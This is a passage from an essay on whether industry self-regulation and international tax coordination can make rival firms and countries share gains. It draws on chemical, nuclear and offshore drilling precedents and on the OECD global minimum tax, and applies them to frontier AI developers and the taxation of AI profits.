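Shared blame can bring rivals together, but the chemical companies' experience suggests that it is not enough to make them keep their promises. Each company benefits when the industry's reputation improves, whether or not it contributed. Frontier AI developers are in the same position, since Anthropic's worry about other companies' accidents does not oblige any rival to be more careful.

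Inspection is not enough either if auditors check the wrong thing or nobody acts on what they find. The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditors and has no legal force, so it resembles Responsible Care after 2005 more than INPO. But it asks auditors to check whether safety controls work, which is more demanding than checking that a company has a plan. It also covers only six companies, which can watch one another more easily than 160 can.

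Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists a credible outside threat, from a government or campaigners, as a feature of effective programs. King and Lenox add that these outsiders must know enough to judge each company's performance. Hiring people with that knowledge is expensive in AI. INPO could pay its inspectors industry salaries, but a nonprofit evaluator or government agency would struggle to match what frontier developers pay their researchers.

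AI developers could jointly own an insurer, as nuclear plant operators do. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the insurer to charge careless companies more. But the insurer would need a way to judge how dangerous a model is, and it would do little to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to insure.

Inspection by rivals would be harder in AI than it was in nuclear power. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explains why the INPO model would not easily fit offshore drilling. Oil companies have proprietary information to protect, and meetings between their executives raise antitrust issues that are less of a concern for regulated utilities. Both problems apply to AI developers. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could learn a lot from two weeks inside Anthropic, so independent evaluators are more realistic than peers.

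CFC makers are a better precedent for companies that compete hard, since they accepted limits that also applied to their rivals. But DuPont could sell its customers a substitute. An AI developer that postpones a more capable model has no comparable product to sell in its place, unless customers will pay more for a safer one. Secret AI research would also be much harder to detect than a gas that spreads through the atmosphere.

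The treaty's trade restrictions gave governments a reason to join because they ended once a country accepted the treaty's limits. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could have a similar effect if the United States offered to lift them in return for verified limits on AI development. Restrictions that stay in place whatever China does may slow its developers, but they give its government no reason to accept limits.

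Deaths on offshore oil rigs show how much a common rule can matter even when the companies are the same. From 2004 to 2009, workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, although many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators required companies to show that they had a system for managing dangers. In the United States, the industry's trade association successfully resisted a similar requirement for years, and one industry representative told the commission that the association's own standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". Differences in working conditions and safety culture could explain part of the gap. But companies operating under the stricter North Sea rules could clearly afford them, and many did not apply the same approach in the Gulf of Mexico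 until the government required it.

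## Countries that cut company taxes to compete, and the global minimum tax

The public gets most of its share of a company's profits through tax, and countries compete for companies by lowering that tax. The long history of corporate tax therefore shows how competition affects the sharing of gains. However, the decision here belongs to governments, which give up money they could have collected for the public when they cut the tax, whereas an AI developer that refuses to share keeps the money for its owners.

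### Why each country cuts its rate

Suppose companies report $100 billion of profit in each of two countries, A and B. Both countries tax profit at 30 percent and care only about revenue. Companies move $5 billion of profit to the country with the lower rate for each percentage point of difference between the two rates.

| A's rate | B's rate | A collects | B collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | $30 billion | $30 billion |
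| 25% | 30% | $31.25 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 25% | 22.5% | $21.9 billion | $25.3 billion |
| 20% | 20% | $20 billion | $20 billion |

When A cuts its rate to 25 percent, it gains $25 billion of B's profit and collects more than before. B then does best by cutting to 22.5 percent. If *t* is A's rate and *s* is B's, both in percentage points, A's revenue in billions of dollars is

*t*(100 + 5(*s* − *t*))/100,

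which is largest when *t* = 10 + *s*/2. A therefore cuts its own rate by half a point for every point that B cuts, and B responds to A in the same way. They stop at 20 percent. By then each country has the same profit to tax as at the start, but companies pay $20 billion less in total. If companies moved $10 billion for each point, the cuts would continue to 10 percent.

A minimum rate of 25 percent would stop both countries from cutting further to attract profit, so they would both charge 25 percent and collect $25 billion. Each government would be better off with the minimum, although each would gain more by secretly breaking it.

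### How far rates have fallen

The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent by 2001, according to *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2002). In 1992, a European Union committee recommended a minimum rate of 30 percent, when every European rate was higher except a special Irish rate for manufacturers. The minimum never became law, and ten years later a third of the Union's members had rates at or below it.

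Some governments said openly that they were competing. In 2010, Britain announced that it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20 group of large economies, and it cut its rate from 28 to 20 percent during the parliament elected that year, as Devereux recounts in *Tax Competition*. It raised the rate to 25 percent in 2023.

Across a much wider group of countries, the average rate fell from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.7 percent in 2019, and was 21.2 percent in 2025, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise* (2025). The decline had almost stopped several years before the first countries began charging the global minimum tax in 2024. The tax itself therefore cannot explain the slowdown, though governments may have expected a minimum tax.

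### Do countries respond to one another?

Tax rates could fall together without competition if governments adopted the same economic ideas or faced the same problems. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, tried to distinguish competition from these other explanations using data on 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. They estimated how each country's tax changed with the average tax in the others.

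The study measured company tax in two ways. The statutory rate, the rate written in law, affects where a multinational reports its profits. The effective marginal rate, which also takes account of deductions, measures how much tax discourages an extra investment that would only just be worth making. Countries responded to each other on both measures, but only if they let capital move freely across their borders. If shared ideas explained these responses, countries with capital controls should have responded too, so the pattern points to competition.

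The estimates also imply the tax rates that countries should have reached once each had responded to all the others. These implied rates fell substantially over the period, in line with actual rates, and the removal of capital controls explains almost all of the fall. The 2002 version of the study found that high-tax countries responded more strongly than low-tax ones.

The study's preferred method gives every other country equal weight, which makes it harder to distinguish a reaction to particular rivals from a worldwide trend. Later estimates of the reaction vary in size, and researchers who study American states disagree even about its direction.

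Governments seem to respond most to the tax rates of large countries. *Does trade liberalization trigger tax competition?* (Exbrayat, 2016) used data on up to 26 OECD countries from 1982 to 2006 and found that governments moved their rates towards those of more populous countries. In 2017, the United States cut its federal company tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. *Tax Spillovers from U.S. Corporate Income Tax Reform* (Beer, Klemm and Matheson, 2018) estimated that other countries would lose an average of 1.6 to 4.5 percent of their tax revenue from multinationals if they kept their own taxes unchanged, and 5.2 to 13.5 percent if they reacted as they had in the past. On these tentative figures, most of the loss in the second case would come from the other countries' own tax cuts.

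Governments' preferences also mattered. Left-wing governments were less likely to cut rates, according to *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025). Some governments may therefore have wanted lower company taxes even without competition, just as some AI owners may be unwilling to share their gains regardless of what their rivals do.

### Why revenue did not fall with the rates

Corporate tax revenue has grown despite this competition, which suggests that competition did not simply erode the public's share. Corporate tax made up 12.3 percent of all tax revenue in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), and 17.3 percent in 2023. In 2023 it averaged 3.5 percent of GDP across 135 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). In low-income countries, it rose from 0.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.1 percent.

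Company tax revenue depends on taxable profit as well as the tax rate. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments commonly lowered their rates while taxing a broader range of profit. Devereux adds that profits may also have grown, perhaps because companies could operate more freely across borders.

Governments have also narrowed what they tax, a way they can compete without lowering the headline rate. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* finds that each additional narrowing is associated with a 0.38 percentage point fall in the effective tax rate a multinational's subsidiaries pay.

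Company tax revenue can stay steady as a share of GDP while owners keep more. Suppose that profits rise from 10 to 13.2 percent of GDP while the tax rate falls from 28 to 21.2 percent. The government collects 2.8 percent of GDP both times, so all of the growth in profits goes to the owners, who keep 10.4 percent of GDP after tax instead of 7.2 percent.

Several things also keep competition from pushing company tax rates close to zero. *Tax Competition and the Myth of the ‘Race to the Bottom’* (2013) argues that governments face less pressure than theory predicts and still tax capital. Many companies cannot easily move, and others want to stay near similar businesses. A tax on unusually high profits also falls partly on foreign shareholders, which makes it attractive to the country that collects it.

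### How the 15 percent minimum works

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD calls it Pillar Two. A country can still charge less, but other countries can then collect the difference.

Suppose that a German company reports $10 billion of profit in a tax haven that charges 5 percent. Ignoring deductions, the minimum tax changes the haven's choices as follows:

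| | Haven collects | Germany collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion |
| Minimum tax, haven charges 5% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Minimum tax, haven charges 15% | $1.5 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion |

Once Germany applies the rule, the haven's low rate no longer saves the company money. The haven can then raise its own tax to 15 percent and collect the extra $1 billion without becoming less attractive. It usually does this through a domestic top-up tax, which takes priority over Germany's claim.

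If the parent company's country does not collect the top-up tax, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it, even on profits earned in the parent's own country. The rule makes staying out of the agreement expensive, much as the trade rules in the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals did for countries outside that treaty.

The minimum tax seems to have changed what havens do. Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large increases in corporate tax revenue, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives and looser regulation. For example, a haven could collect the 15 percent tax and use some of it to subsidize the companies that paid.

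### The exemption for American companies

The United States withdrew from the project in January 2025, on the first day of Trump's second term. It objected most strongly to the backstop, which could make an American company's foreign subsidiary owe other governments tax on profits earned in the United States. In May, Congress considered a retaliatory tax, section 899, on people and companies from countries whose taxes it thought unfair. In June, the G7 group of large rich economies agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

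In January 2026, the more than 140 countries in the OECD's wider tax group set out detailed rules for the exemption for American groups. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, other countries cannot charge these groups under the parent-country rule or the backstop, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they report profits. The official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough.

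The American rules are less strict on havens because they average a company's tax rate across foreign countries, whereas the global minimum applies to each country separately. A company with equal profits in a country that taxes them at 25 percent and one that taxes them at 5 percent has an average rate of 15 percent, so the haven's low rate can still save it money.

The exemption also changes the haven's choice of tax rate. In the German example, the haven lost nothing by charging 15 percent. If the company were American, no other country could use the global rules to collect the tax the haven didn't charge, so a low rate could attract profit again. A haven might try to charge the higher rate only to companies that would otherwise owe the top-up elsewhere. In September 2026, the OECD's wider tax group agreed that such conditional taxes will generally not count towards the minimum and set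 out how its members will review one another's laws, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework For Legislative Reviews* (2026).

The United States, unlike Bermuda, could resist the backstop by threatening to retaliate. If a country expects to collect $1 billion from American companies but lose $3 billion to American retaliation, it is better off not collecting the tax. A rule that penalizes outsiders works only if its members are willing to bear the cost of enforcing it, and they were unwilling to do so against the largest economy.

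But they kept the minimum for most other multinationals and the domestic top-up taxes for American ones. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The agreement survived one powerful country's refusal, which would have ended a promise that depended on everyone joining.

The exemption could still weaken the agreement over time. Other countries feared that it would put their own companies at a disadvantage. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) raises the possibility that some multinationals will move their headquarters to the United States, or that other governments will change their tax laws to qualify for the same treatment. In January 2026, the United States was the only country that qualified.

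The exemption covers the leading American AI developers, so the strongest parts of the global minimum do not apply to the companies most likely to earn very large profits from AI. The package also relaxed the rules on tax credits for research, which a country could use to attract AI laboratories without cutting its headline rate.

### How easily AI companies could move their profits

An AI developer's profits may be much easier to move than its buildings or staff. A subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the rights to a model and charge the rest of the group for using it. If a German subsidiary sells $1 billion of AI services and pays the owner $900 million in royalties, Germany can tax at most the remaining $100 million. Tax authorities can challenge royalties that differ from what unrelated companies would pay, but they have few comparable deals to help them judge the price of a frontier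 model.

A company can choose where to build a data center but cannot move it afterwards, so a government has a reason to offer a low tax before construction and raise it later. Devereux describes this as a general problem with taxing investment, and companies that foresee it may demand a long-term tax guarantee. The host country also cannot expect to tax all the profit from the models that run there. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing from cloud companies. Those companies earn the profit on the data center, while Anthropic earns the profit on the model, which it can report in another country.

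Staff move between companies more easily than between countries. The leading American developers are concentrated around San Francisco, where an engineer can change employers without moving house. This clustering lets governments tax salaries and gains on shares without losing many people, but most of the revenue goes to the places that already have AI companies.

Taxes on workers would raise less money if AI replaced many of them. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that revenue from taxes on labor and consumption could fall just when people most need redistribution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council, but the company had no input into the paper.

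*The future of tax policy* (2026) recommends distinguishing AI that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, could fall on both. If it raised the cost of designing a medicine or running a factory, it could reduce investment, whereas a tax on a household's chatbot subscription would work like an ordinary sales tax.

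Another of their principles, according to the summary *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, is to tax profits from scarce things that are hard to reproduce, such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. In a closed economy, a high tax on these profits does little harm because the land or data would exist anyway. Tax competition complicates this advice because a company can transfer the rights to a dataset to a subsidiary abroad, though it cannot move land.

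Korinek and Lockwood consider a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and accumulate their own resources. Taxing these systems would be like harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate would depend on how much people value the present over the future. But if the systems could move to another country, governments might cut that rate to compete for them, as they have with company taxes.

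### What countries without a frontier developer could collect

Suppose an American developer earns $100 billion in profit, of which $40 billion comes from foreign customers. If it reports all the profit in the United States, the federal government can collect $21 billion at the 21 percent rate, and the customers' countries may collect no profit tax. If it reports the $40 billion in a tax haven whose domestic top-up tax brings the rate to 15 percent, the haven collects $6 billion, and the customers' countries still get nothing. The global minimum raises the tax on shifted profits, but the revenue does not go to the places where people use AI or lose work to it.

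Those countries can tax sales instead, since companies can't move customers abroad as easily as profits. With a value-added tax of 20 percent, a country whose households spend $1 billion a year before tax on AI subscriptions collects $200 million. Businesses can usually reclaim the tax, so it falls mostly on sales to final consumers, roughly as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. But the developer may raise prices to cover the tax, in which case consumers pay it and the developer shares none of its gains.

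Digital services taxes are an attempt to make the companies pay. France, for example, charges 3 percent of the revenue that large technology companies earn from certain digital services in the country. Because the tax is on revenue, even a company without profits owes it. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17 billion. If a country accounted for 5 percent of that revenue, a 3 percent tax would raise about $26 million for the quarter. But most existing digital services taxes target businesses such as online advertising and marketplaces, so governments might have to rewrite them to cover AI subscriptions.

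The United States objects to these taxes because they fall mainly on American companies. Canada dropped its own in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments have negotiated for years over a common international system that could replace the national taxes, but they have not put one into effect. In autumn 2026, they asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

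American proposals for sharing AI's gains would not fill this gap, since Sanders's stock levy and OpenAI's suggested fund would both benefit Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause partly to send money to people whose own governments could not tax the winning AI company.

A country without an AI developer can also buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's oil fund does with companies around the world. Anthropic's stock market listing made this easier, but the share price already reflects the profits investors expect. A government that buys at that price comes out ahead only if AI companies earn more than expected, and poor countries can least afford the shares.
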